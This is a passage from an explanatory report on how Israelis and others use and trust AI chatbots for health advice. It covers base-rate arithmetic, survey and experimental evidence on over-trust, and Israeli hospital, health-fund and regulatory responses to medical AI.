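The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools. The Los Angeles system's advantage may therefore come mainly from the record, the structured interview and the physician at the end, rather than from greater medical knowledge.

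### What 90% accuracy means when serious illness is rare

Even a chatbot that is right most of the time will raise many more false alarms than true ones if few of its users are seriously ill. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about the same symptom, that 10 of them have a serious illness, and that the chatbot is right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
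|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot raises the alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Chatbot reassures | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The chatbot finds nine of the ten sick people and misses one. It also alarms 99 healthy people, because 10% of a large group is more than 90% of a very small one. A person who receives an alarm therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being seriously ill, or about 8%. In general,

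chance of illness after an alarm = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of users who are seriously ill, s is the share of sick people the chatbot detects, and f is the share of healthy people it wrongly alarms. Here p is 0.01, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the person's estimated chance of serious illness from 1% to 8%, which may well justify seeing a doctor. Reassurance lowers that estimate to about 0.1% (1 ÷ 892). But the one patient wrongly reassured may be the one who most needed to go to hospital, and nothing in the reply distinguishes them from the other 891.

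The same chatbot would seem much more accurate in an emergency room. If 200 of 1,000 people there were seriously ill, it would find 180 of them and alarm 80 healthy people, so its alarms would be right 69% of the time. This is one reason accuracy among hospital patients doesn't carry over to people at home. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a chatbot that told all 1,000 home users not to worry would be right 99% of the time but miss every serious illness.

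The low error rates in the Clalit study could likewise mean that most people advised to get a rarely needed test don't need it. If 10 of 1,000 people need a particular test and the models' average rates apply, the models would almost never wrongly advise against it (0.6% of 10 people). But they would recommend it to about 53 people who don't need it (5.4% of 990), or roughly five for every person who does. At the 42.8% rate for thyroid ultrasounds, about 424 people would get an unnecessary recommendation.

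A second, independent check removes most false alarms. If a doctor who is also right 90% of the time sees the 108 people whom the chatbot alarmed, the doctor will still suspect illness in about 10 of the 99 healthy people and 8 of the 9 sick ones. The chance that an alarm is right rises from 8% to 45%, but the doctor misses about one sick patient whom the chatbot caught. Asking the same chatbot again would help much less, because it is likely to repeat its first mistake, particularly if the patient leaves out the same detail.

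## Do people trust AI more than its accuracy warrants?

People say they are fairly wary of AI in medicine, but in experiments they often believe wrong medical answers, especially when the errors are subtle. Which answers people believe is therefore a more serious problem than how much they trust AI overall. Assuta's 56% figure measures a general opinion, so it can't show what people do with a particular answer.

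### What a trust percentage measures

Stated trust is how much people tell a pollster they trust AI in general, while reliance is acting on an AI answer. Trust is well placed when people believe the right answers and doubt the wrong ones.

Two groups can report the same trust and face very different risks. Suppose that a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly. One group believes 65% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, while another believes 56% of its answers whether they are correct or not. Both groups believe 56% overall (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 20 = 56), but the less discerning group accepts wrong answers almost three times as often. (These numbers are invented.)

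How much people say they trust AI is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the participating physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. Patients can also act on advice they don't fully trust, as Gallup's figures on skipped visits showed.

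### How much trust people report

The closest international counterpart to Assuta's trust figure comes from *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. While 57.6% had a positive general view of AI in medicine, only 43.6% trusted it to give accurate information about their diagnosis, 12 points below Assuta's figure. Israel apparently did not take part, since the questionnaire was available in 26 languages but not in Hebrew or Arabic, and none of the researchers listed an Israeli affiliation.

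The 12-point difference is weak evidence that Israelis are more trusting. The patients chose whether to pick up and complete a form, and they answered in 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. They were also more likely to be ill than the general public, and sicker patients were more wary. Of 199 patients in poor health, 29% had a rather negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 5% of those in very good health. Few patients preferred AI to work alone (4.4%) or a doctor to diagnose without it (6.6%).

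King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,093 adults in March. If an AI system approved by the National Health Service disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis, 55% would want a second doctor to review it, 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor, 9% would want to decide for themselves, and 7% would follow the AI.

The 7% is low given that the answer applied only "if evidence shows it is more accurate than doctors" in that type of case. Most respondents preferred another option even when they could assume the AI was better. That could be rational, since a second doctor provides an independent check and respondents could choose only one answer. When another question let them choose several circumstances in which AI might make decisions without review, 23% chose proof that AI was more accurate than professionals.

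Trust in AI also depends on what it is compared with. Half of the British respondents compared AI with "a doctor", and the other half with a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift. In the first group, 58% trusted the doctor more than the AI to predict patients' risk of stroke, compared with 45% in the second, although the description of the AI was the same. Neither comparison covers an Israeli who has to wait weeks for a specialist.

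People seem more willing to let AI replace a doctor's visit than overrule a doctor. Of the 866 British respondents who had used chatbots for health, 21% (roughly 9% of all adults) had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response. But 76% of the 866 said a chatbot's response had encouraged them to seek professional help.

One survey suggests that people trust AI chatbots almost as much as doctors. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, the average trust rating was 3.82 for physicians, 3.66 for AI chatbots and 3.26 for search engines, apparently on a five-point scale. This is compatible with the British result, because a respondent could rate both doctors and chatbots highly and still side with the doctor when the two disagree.

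### Have half of Americans made a health decision with AI alone?

Americans have become less open to AI in their care while using it more. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 42% of adults were open to it in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The 2026 poll of 1,007 adults had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the 2024 poll had the same margin, chance could account for only about 5 of the 10 points (√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9). The share who believed AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%.

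Much more alarmingly, the same poll found that 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. Ohio State's press release gives this as a share of adults surveyed, and the video in Ohio State Wexner Medical Center's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* (2026) refers to "half of Americans". However, SSRS, which conducted the poll, has a page about it whose web address contains the words "among those who use AI", so the 51% may be a share of AI users only.

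Ohio State's percentages are almost certainly shares of AI users rather than all adults. A few weeks after its poll, KFF found that only 32% of adults had used AI for any health information or advice in the past year, so it is very unlikely that 51% had used it for an important health decision, even over a longer period. Ohio State's figure of 62% for using AI to understand symptoms is also more than twice what Pew and KFF found among all adults. *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, gives the 62% as a share of AI users but the 51% as a share of all respondents.

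The 51% amounts to about 26% of American adults if the base is the half who use chatbots, or about 17% if it is only the third who use AI for health. Either share is tens of millions of people, but respondents decided for themselves what counted as an important decision, which could be stopping a prescribed drug or choosing a new diet.

The fall in openness is compatible with this reliance because the questions concern different uses. Someone may object to a hospital using AI in their treatment but still ask ChatGPT about a rash at home, where they choose what to ask and can ignore the answer.

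### Does familiarity increase trust?

People who use AI for health report much more trust in it than people who don't. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc*, a 2026 survey of 1,043 Americans, found that 88% of users trusted AI in health care, compared with 38% of non-users. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) also found that 88% of users trust the information, but only 14% trust it completely. Nine in ten said they take steps to check it, though only 41% talk to a health professional. The share who check was much lower in the Neaman Institute's study, at 38%.

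These figures do not show that using AI creates trust. People who distrust it are less likely to try it, and people who notice a bad answer may stop using it. If 100 people try a chatbot and 40 stop because they no longer trust it, the remaining users will all trust it, even though using it made 40 people trust it less.

Trends over time also suggest that using AI doesn't simply make people trust it more. In the Angus Reid report, overall trust fell from 52% in 2024 to 44%, and openness fell similarly in Ohio State's poll. Meanwhile, Rock Health found that the use of chatbots for health doubled in a year. Something else, such as news about AI's effects on jobs, may have reduced trust, but any increase from wider use was too small to offset the decline.

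The American figures also suggest that Israelis are not unusually trusting of AI. If 54% of Israelis use AI to assess their condition, and users and non-users trust it at the rates in the Angus Reid report (88% and 38%), 65% of Israelis would trust it, more than the 56% in Assuta's survey. This estimate is probably too high, because only 14% of the Americans counted as users, and such a small group is likely to be keener on AI than Israel's larger group of users.

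In Chen and Cui's *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, a randomized survey experiment with 1,762 US adults, mentioning that a doctor used AI lowered trust in the doctor and the intention to seek help. Studies give conflicting results on whether people who say they know more about AI trust it more. EMARKETER's *Consumers who know a lot about AI are less trusting* reports that people who considered themselves very knowledgeable about AI trusted AI-assisted diagnoses the least. Busch and colleagues found the reverse among hospital patients, with 77% of self-described AI experts confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 48.5% of all patients.

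Differences in the questions could explain much of this conflict. Chen and Cui measured trust in a doctor who uses AI. People who know AI well may think less of a doctor who seems to need it, or may doubt that the doctor will check its output. Busch and colleagues asked about AI's promise for health care in general. Neither survey question covered patients using a chatbot themselves. Both studies also relied on people to rate their own knowledge, and those ratings may reflect enthusiasm or confidence as much as understanding.

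Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning people to good or bad AI assistants. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used this design with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. In the main experiments, participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. For the first four, the model always argued for the right answer with one group and the wrong answer with another. The researchers then measured how often the model persuaded people on the fifth.

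Participants learned which model to trust only when they were told the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without it, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

The questions were not medical, but patients often lack feedback too, since a cold clears up whether the advice was good or bad. Frequent use could therefore make patients more comfortable with a chatbot without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Participants started with considerable trust, which fell only when they saw evidence of errors. In another experiment, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, though the human advisers were fellow participants, not experts.

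### Can people recognize a wrong medical answer?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested whether people without medical training can tell good medical answers from bad ones (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). They took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from a health website and had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then chose 30 AI answers from each group and 30 of the doctors' replies.

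About 100 people tried to guess who had written the answers and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were just as confident when they were wrong. Another 96 people judged the answers without knowing the source.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
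| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants accepted the less accurate AI answers almost as often as the accurate ones, with a gap of 8 points. The gap would be much wider if trust closely followed accuracy.

The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence. The MIT study found no statistically significant difference in trust between low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers, although *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites it as showing that patients often trust AI more than clinicians even when the AI is wrong. The doctors' answers were also short replies written on a website, some with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. Other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and all the AI answers together.

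An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" if one physician called it accurate and the other three answered "maybe", so some of the 87% may have accepted advice that was incomplete or debatable rather than dangerous. The participants also judged single answers to other people's questions, and GPT-3 is far weaker than the models of 2026.

A newer experiment found that people are much better at spotting obvious errors. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. The advice was accurate in ten and inaccurate in five. On average, 75% of participants judged an accurate answer to be accurate, and 23% judged an inaccurate answer to be accurate.

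The most likely reason for the difference from the MIT result is that many of the errors were blatant. Only 11% thought it was accurate to tell a person with recurring heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous. More people, 36%, accepted a more plausible error, in which a chatbot attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. The exact percentages are uncertain because Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. As chatbots improve, their remaining errors are likely to be less obvious and therefore harder to catch.

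The wording of an answer did little to help participants judge its accuracy. They generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its reply included words such as "probably". Disclaimers did not reliably make them want a second opinion. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), respondents valued AI answers for their clear explanations and objective tone, which incorrect answers can also have.

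### Why the label "AI" lowers trust

People trust health advice somewhat less when they are told it comes from AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly told 1,502 US adults that the advice they were reading came from a human nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 when attributed to the AI nurse and 3.21 when attributed to ChatGPT. Describing the AI nurse as a specialist trained on medical data made no significant difference.

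The MIT researchers also found that participants trusted accurate AI answers more when the answers were labeled as a doctor's. Physicians had a similar bias, rating AI answers lower than doctors' answers only when they knew the source.

This helps explain how people can be wary in surveys and still accept poor answers. A survey question gives people only the label "AI" to judge, while a patient at home also reads a clear reply about their own symptoms. Assuta's 56% mostly reflects reactions to the label, unless respondents were thinking of answers they had received.

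How credible people found advice depended about as much on whether they expected it as on its source. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux when chest discomfort was unlikely to be a heart attack. Participants rated surprising advice 0.48 points less credible than expected advice in the chest pain case, and 0.20 points less credible in a case about diet. The result shows that people can reject correct advice because it sounds wrong, though doubting reassurance about chest pain may be a sensible precaution.

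People with experience using AI tools gave higher ratings to the human nurse as well as to the AI sources. Some of the extra trust that AI users report in surveys may therefore come from being more trusting in general, rather than from what they have learned about AI.

### When trust does harm, and when distrust does

How much trust is warranted depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a visit to a doctor would reliably correct any error. Relying on a chatbot without that visit makes sense only if

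(1 − p) × H < C

where p is the chance that the chatbot's answer is right, H is the harm if it is wrong, and C is the cost of the visit in time and money. If the visit takes one afternoon and an error would mean ten lost afternoons, p must be above 90%. If the harm is equivalent to 1,000 lost afternoons, p must be above 99.9%.

In the Oxford trial, the models working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for the minor problem but not for the serious one. People using the models did so less than 35% of the time, which is not accurate enough for either. The strongest evidence that people trust AI too much is therefore that they skip medical visits because of it when they may have an illness that needs prompt treatment, and that they often cannot recognize a plausible error. Even a question that seems minor can lead to serious harm. The TAIGHA study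 cites a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromide poisoning after following advice on eating less salt.

Too little trust is also a problem. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues, who offered people a free diagnosis of their stress from either a human or a computer and described both as equally accurate. 40% signed up for the human's diagnosis and 26% for the computer's, so about a third of the people who would have accepted a diagnosis from a human went without one when a computer offered it. A computer is often cheaper or faster, so refusing it can mean waiting longer for the same information.

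Distrust of AI can keep people away from doctors too. Chen and Cui's participants were least willing to seek help from a doctor who used AI extensively. EMARKETER reports that 66% of American physicians now use AI in their practices. The doctors in the study were imaginary, though, and patients may react differently to a family doctor they have known for years.

Distrust may harm patients most when it extends to hospital AI, because some of these systems have performed well in large studies. EMARKETER cites a Swedish study of 80,000 mammograms in which radiologists using AI found 20% more cancers than radiologists without it. A woman who declined an AI-supported reading because ChatGPT, a different technology, had once misled her could miss an early diagnosis.

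## How are Israeli doctors, health providers and the state responding?

The main measures that Israeli hospitals, health funds and officials have announced since 2025 concern AI used by clinicians or run by health organizations. They barely address the chatbots that patients choose for themselves. Doctors mostly learn that a patient has used a chatbot when the patient mentions it, and some complain that this use leads to requests for unnecessary tests.

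| Measure | Whose AI it concerns | What it changes for someone who asks ChatGPT at home |
|---|---|---|
| Assuta's assistant with Microsoft, in development in August 2026 | Doctors' | Nothing directly |
| Meuhedet's AI search | A health fund's, for its members | Offers another place to ask, so far mainly about services |
| Health Ministry's block on chatbots, June 2026 | Staff's, in government hospitals | Nothing |
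| Knesset Health Committee discussions, from January 2025 | Mainly clinicians' | Nothing directly |
| Regulatory trial, announced July 2026 | Three companies', tested in hospitals and patients' homes | Nothing, outside the pilots |

### Patients who arrive with an AI answer

Doctors at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa, are seeing more patients who have consulted AI before an appointment. Some ask for extensive tests that several AI platforms recommended, according to Rambam's *Dr. AI Will See You Now* (2026). Shahar Shelly, who directs the hospital's neurology department and an AI laboratory at the Technion, warns that an MRI scan can reveal a chance finding that leads to more tests and treatment without helping the patient. Shelly considers AI very good at identifying possible diagnoses, but argues that doctors must also judge how likely each one is before ordering tests.

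Shelly's hospital also cites Technion research in which AI systems tended to recommend comprehensive testing to minimize risk. That seems to conflict with the Clalit study, in which models recommended something unnecessary in only 5.4% of cases. Consulting several chatbots could explain part of the difference. If three chatbots each had a 5.4% chance of recommending an unneeded test and erred independently, at least one would recommend one about 15% of the time (1 − 0.946³). The real increase would be smaller, because chatbots often make the same mistakes.

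Doctors also see a skewed sample of AI users. A neurologist meets the people a chatbot encouraged to seek care, but not those it reassured, unless they fall ill later. To doctors, AI could therefore seem to cause excess testing even if it prevented as many visits as it prompted. Rambam does not report how many patients or tests were involved, so its doctors' reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

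Speakers at Ynet and the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*'s health conference in November 2026 talked more about AI in hospitals. In the Hebrew Ynet article *First Interpret It Yourselves, Then Turn to AI*, Hadar (2026) reports warnings about wrong diagnoses that frighten patients, trainees who lose their skills, and doctors who approve AI's conclusions without scrutiny. The advice in the title addresses the last two problems. Doctors who see the AI's answer before reading a scan may simply agree with it, so reading the scan first provides an independent check.

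Avi Tsur, chief medical officer of the AI center at Sheba, a large hospital near Tel Aviv, told the conference that AI had become a large part of doctors' work. Tsur estimated that half of American doctors use OpenEvidence, an app they consult about diagnosis and treatment. Sheba and Ichilov add a secure connection to the patient's medical record.

### What American doctors object to

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organization, surveyed 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The section on patients asked how much physicians wanted patients to use AI for nine tasks.

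| Task | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or definitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting pathology results | 26% | 23% | 31% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 25% | 21% | 31% |
| Second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment | 22% | 18% | 37% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 21% | 14% | 40% |
| Interpreting laboratory results | 21% | 16% | 43% |
| Reviewing the last visit note | 10% | 12% | 50% |
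| Personalized questions about their own health | 14% | 10% | 55% |
| General health questions | 8% | 7% | 64% |
| Questions about medicines and side effects | 9% | 8% | 68% |

The press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) overstates physicians' opposition when it says that nearly half "strongly oppose" patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. Only about a quarter would never want patients to do this. The share reaches 46% for radiology and 49% for pathology only if we add those who would rarely want it. The question also did not specify that the patient would have no doctor's help.

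Among physicians, 40% wanted patients to use AI to interpret new symptoms, the task closest to Assuta's 54% figure, and 35% did not. They were almost evenly divided on second opinions, which are closer to Assuta's trust question. Doctors may object most to AI reading scans and tissue samples because those tests often concern cancer and because patients have no simple way to check the answer, whereas a blood test usually comes with a normal range printed beside the result.

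Many doctors do not know when a patient has consulted AI. In the AMA survey, 30% thought most of their patients were probably using it, but only 8% said most patients told them so, and 29% said no patient ever had. A doctor cannot correct a chatbot's mistake without hearing about it. Asking each patient what they have read would take little time, and most doctors seem unlikely to react badly to the answer, since 70% thought it was either positive or harmless for patients to use general chatbots for health.

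Hadar's article describes Tsur's estimate as about half of American doctors using AI for diagnosis. In the AMA survey, only 17% of respondents used a tool for assistive diagnosis in their practice, while 39% used AI to summarize research and standards of care. A doctor who looks up a treatment in OpenEvidence could be counted only in the 39%. The survey's headline figure of 81% for doctors' use of AI includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered, so 72% definitely used at least one.

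### Assuta's assistant for doctors

Assuta, which published the survey, is building AI for its doctors. The Jerusalem Post's *Assuta, Microsoft develop AI doctors' assistant to transcribe, document visits* describes a system still in development in August 2026. Before a visit, it is meant to read the patient's file and summarize earlier diagnoses, medicines, recent tests and past treatments. During the visit, once it has the necessary approvals, it will record the conversation and draft a full medical document, including the examination findings and the doctor's recommendations. Afterward, it is meant to identify when the patient needs a test or another appointment and help schedule one.

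The doctor must review, correct and approve the draft before it enters the record. Assuta describes the system as decision support only and says doctors remain responsible for diagnosis, tests and treatment. A doctor, not the patient, judges the AI's output, as at the virtual clinic in Los Angeles.

Approval protects patients only if doctors read carefully. To use invented numbers, if 50 of every 1,000 drafts contained an important error and doctors caught 80% of them, ten errors would still enter patients' records. The Jerusalem Post lists the likely errors as omitted details, confusion between patients and invented information. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The summary prepared before the visit is harder to check than the draft written after it. A doctor can compare the draft with a conversation that has just ended, but checking the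 summary means opening the original documents, which is the work the system is supposed to save.

Mistakes in such documents could also reach patients' chatbots. If a patient uploads a visit summary that omits a drug allergy, nothing in the summary will alert the chatbot to the omission.

Assuta hopes to save hundreds of doctors' working hours a month, which could allow more appointments and shorter waits. If it saved 300 hours a month and used them all for 15-minute visits, its doctors could see 1,200 more patients a month, or about 14,000 a year. Assuta serves more than 1.5 million patients, so the project is unlikely to greatly shorten the waits that may lead Israelis to ask a chatbot.

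### A health fund's AI for its members

The health fund Meuhedet has built an AI tool, Noach, that its members use directly. According to a promotional article in The Jerusalem Post, members can type or speak ordinary questions in the fund's app, such as whether a doctor is available on Thursday or where to get vaccinated before a trip to India. Noach also finds documents and helps members who can't find their test results in the app.

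At launch, most of this concerned services rather than medicine. Meuhedet promised that members would "soon" be able to ask what last week's blood test meant. That feature would compete directly with ChatGPT and could have an advantage if it used the member's record. The meaning of a slightly low hemoglobin level depends on whether it has been the same for ten years or was normal last month. A general chatbot can take that history into account only if the patient supplies the earlier results.

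A fund would also give the explanation in its own name, so members might reasonably treat it as advice from their doctor. Since funds save money when members skip unnecessary visits, an outsider would want to know how often the tool reassured people who later turned out to be ill, as well as how many appointments it saved. Meuhedet reports that tens of thousands of members used Noach's earlier version to find appointments sooner, which shows that members want convenience but not whether the tool is medically accurate.

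Official medical chatbots are already common elsewhere. Gal (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Maariv*, reports that half the countries in the World Health Organization's European region offer them to patients. Gal also reports the organization's warning that medical AI is advancing faster than legislation.

### Why the Health Ministry blocked chatbots in hospitals

In late June 2026, the Health Ministry blocked access to external AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, from computers on government hospital networks. *The Health Ministry Blocked AI in Hospitals, but the Risks Actually Grew* (Hadar, 2026), another Hebrew article for Ynet, traces the decision to a directive the ministry issued in March, as cyber threats to the health system increased during a military operation.

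The block applies only to the network, so doctors can still use the same chatbots on their phones and laptops. One hospital doctor told Hadar that he carries his own laptop everywhere because the hospital blocks so many sites. He does not use AI to help with diagnosis, but it lets him prepare a presentation in a third of the time and a grant application in a tenth.

Shelly distinguishes between two cyber risks. The block prevents attackers from entering the hospital's systems through its connection to an outside service, but it does not help against staff leaking sensitive information. A doctor who wants a quick summary of a case can type it into a phone, where the hospital has even less chance of noticing. The block also does not solve the separate clinical problem of a doctor relying on a wrong answer.

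Safer tools inside the hospital would address more of these risks if they were convenient enough for doctors to prefer them to their phones. The ministry says it is working on dedicated protections that would allow wider use of AI on hospital computers. The block doesn't affect patients, who can still use ChatGPT on their phones, even in a government hospital.

### What the Knesset discussed

The Health Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, discussed AI in the health system on January 13, 2025. According to the committee's minutes (2025), Liron Zohar, deputy head of the Health Ministry's technology division, described established uses in radiology and pathology, as well as a system that interviews psychiatric patients in Hebrew. She also reported rapid growth in medical apps, mainly for patients, that offer initial advice, early diagnosis or monitoring. So the state knew about patients'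 use of medical AI a year before Assuta published its survey.

Zohar compared writing rules for a technology that keeps changing to sailing a ship while building it. She described a "breathing document" of principles that the ministry could revise. She also asked for more flexible purchasing, because the ministry sometimes could not buy a system it had worked on with a company when another supplier held the contract. She explained the worry about a "black box", a system whose users cannot explain how it reached its result. This makes it harder to detect bias and to decide who is responsible for an error.

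A later session focused on doctors' use of open tools such as ChatGPT. It followed a letter to the health minister from Yossi Erblich, founder of Lema'anchem, a non-profit that advises patients. Haredim 10's *Medical advisor warns* reported the letter on March 30, 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *AI use by doctors poses risks to patient safety* quotes the letter's warning that uncontrolled use by medical teams endangers patients' lives. Erblich described a series of serious medical errors.

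The ministry had found no such cases. Ynetnews' *Doctors are using AI, but data is lacking* reports that Zohar acknowledged some might exist, and that neither the ministry nor the health funds had data on how much doctors used AI. The ministry also had no dedicated budget for AI. Its failure to find harm is therefore weak evidence of safety. A hospital investigating a wrong diagnosis would not learn that ChatGPT was involved unless it asked and the doctor admitted it. Erblich's account may overstate harm, because patients who bring their cases to his organization are not a representative sample and may wrongly suspect AI.

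Supporters of regulation argued that chatbots can invent facts. Gadi Neuman, vice president of Lema'anchem, added that incomplete training data could particularly harm minorities, and that without regulation the courts would decide whether a doctor had been right to rely on AI. Yosef Press, the organization's president, opposed discharge letters or recommendations based on AI alone, but did not want a ban.

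Representatives of the health funds and the Israeli Medical Association feared that heavy regulation would delay useful tools. Lilach Tzuler of Clalit said that the Health Ministry already regulates AI-powered medical devices and that doctors used Google long before ChatGPT, "but always with critical judgment". Clalit has its own checklist, OPTICA, for deciding whether to adopt an AI system. CTech describes it as the first comprehensive framework of its kind in an Israeli health organization. Another speaker, Asher Rochberger, said his wife has a syndrome that affects about 50 people in Israel. He said at least half of the doctors they saw had never heard of it, and that AI could have helped them.

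The disagreement depends largely on whether medical training is enough protection against a wrong AI answer. Tzuler's comparison with Google only partly supports the view that it is, because a search leads doctors to pages whose authors they can judge, while a chatbot can give a finished answer about the patient in front of them. In the drug experiment described earlier, most physicians followed an AI system's wrong classification whatever their attitude to AI, which suggests that doctors who are skeptical of AI don't always check its answers. Rochberger's example is a good argument for letting doctors use AI to find possibilities, but not for accepting its conclusions unchecked.

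Ron Katz, who chaired the session, asked the ministry to survey doctors anonymously about their AI use and whether they tell patients about it. Anonymity matters because a doctor may not want to admit pasting a patient's details into ChatGPT. Katz also requested a task force on guidelines and suggested that Israel build its own medical AI from millions of records, "a kind of Waze for health care". On open chatbots, Zohar stressed educating medical staff about their potential and limits. This would help patients only indirectly, by preparing doctors to discuss a chatbot's answers with them.

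### The trial of autonomous medical AI

In July 2026 the Health Ministry and the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds technology companies, chose three companies for a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of technology that does not fit existing rules. The trial covers AI systems that make part of a medical decision themselves, whereas most medical AI has so far advised a clinician who makes the decision. Cahane and Sierra, of the Hebrew University's law faculty, document earlier Israeli sandboxes for self-driving vehicles and financial technology.

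Israel Innovation Authority's *Three Israeli HealthTech Companies Selected to Advance Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes the pilots:

- At Beilinson hospital, Pulsenmore will develop a system to analyze ultrasound scans that pregnant women perform at home. The company wants the system to handle routine scans without a doctor interpreting each one.
- At Ichilov, Cordio Medical will monitor people with heart failure at home using their voices, questionnaires, phones, smartwatches and medical records. The system will look for early signs of decline and recommend changes in medication within a protocol that the treating doctor has set in advance.
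- At Hadassah's two hospitals in Jerusalem, Simahook will test a system that guides health professionals who are not ultrasound specialists as they estimate a fetus's weight.

The systems differ in how much of doctors' work they take over. Simahook's still requires a professional to be present but changes who that can be. With Cordio's, the doctor controls the general rules but not necessarily each recommendation. Pulsenmore's takes over the most, since a doctor might never see a scan that it classifies as normal.

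For such a system, the central safety question is when it must hand the decision to a doctor. Blizovsky, in a July article for Hayadan, argues that a system needs more than a high rate of correct answers. It must also recognize when it lacks enough information to decide. An example with invented numbers shows why. System A makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans but refers 48 of those cases to a doctor. System B makes only 10 errors but refers none of them. If the doctor corrects every referred case, two errors reach patients from A and ten from B, although B is more accurate:

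errors that reach patients = errors made × (1 − share of errors referred)

A system could score perfectly on this measure by referring every scan, but it would save no work, so the pilots have to measure both missed problems and unnecessary referrals. The announcement gives no threshold for either. For Cordio, the doctor's protocol sets a limit, because a patient whose condition falls outside it would need a human decision. For home ultrasound, a blurred or incomplete image is an obvious reason to refer, but a clear image that the system misreads is more dangerous because nothing would trigger a referral.

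General chatbots are rarely tested this way. They can advise a user to see a doctor, but they cannot pass the case on or make sure anyone follows up.

The trial also has commercial aims. The call for proposals, the Israel Innovation Authority's *Regulatory Sandbox for Breakthrough AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2026), opened in the same month that Assuta published its survey. Its selection criteria were the applicants' technology, abilities, business prospects, benefit to the Israeli economy and the regulatory barriers they faced. Patient safety was not a separate criterion, although evaluating safety is one of the trial's stated purposes. A company that hopes to sell its product abroad has good reason to show that the product is safe, but also to want a low threshold for approval, so the ministry's independence will matter when the results come in.

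Some Israeli software already acts without a doctor's approval. The Israeli Medical Association's ethics bureau has discussed a health fund's algorithm that identifies people at risk of hepatitis C and adds a test for it to their next blood draw. The patient is not told, and the treating doctor cannot cancel the test. The test does not require another needle prick and could lead to a cure, but a positive result would surprise a patient who never agreed to be tested.

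### Who is responsible for uploaded records and wrong answers

A medical record has much less protection once it leaves the health system. Doctors and hospitals owe patients confidentiality, so a doctor who pastes an identifiable record into a public chatbot may breach that duty. Patients have no such duty for their own results, and what happens to the results they upload depends heavily on the chatbot company's terms and settings. A discharge letter may also contain details about other people, such as a parent's cancer or a sister's genetic test.

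Adam Arutz, head of information security at the health fund Leumit, told the Knesset committee that many AI companies have loose privacy policies or even sell users' data. He called the field an "unregulated space" and said the Privacy Protection Authority and the Justice Ministry were working on it, but he warned against excessive rules. Leumit uses internal AI tools with strict controls on data. It was also developing a tool to record and summarize therapy sessions, with the patient's consent and without identifying details.

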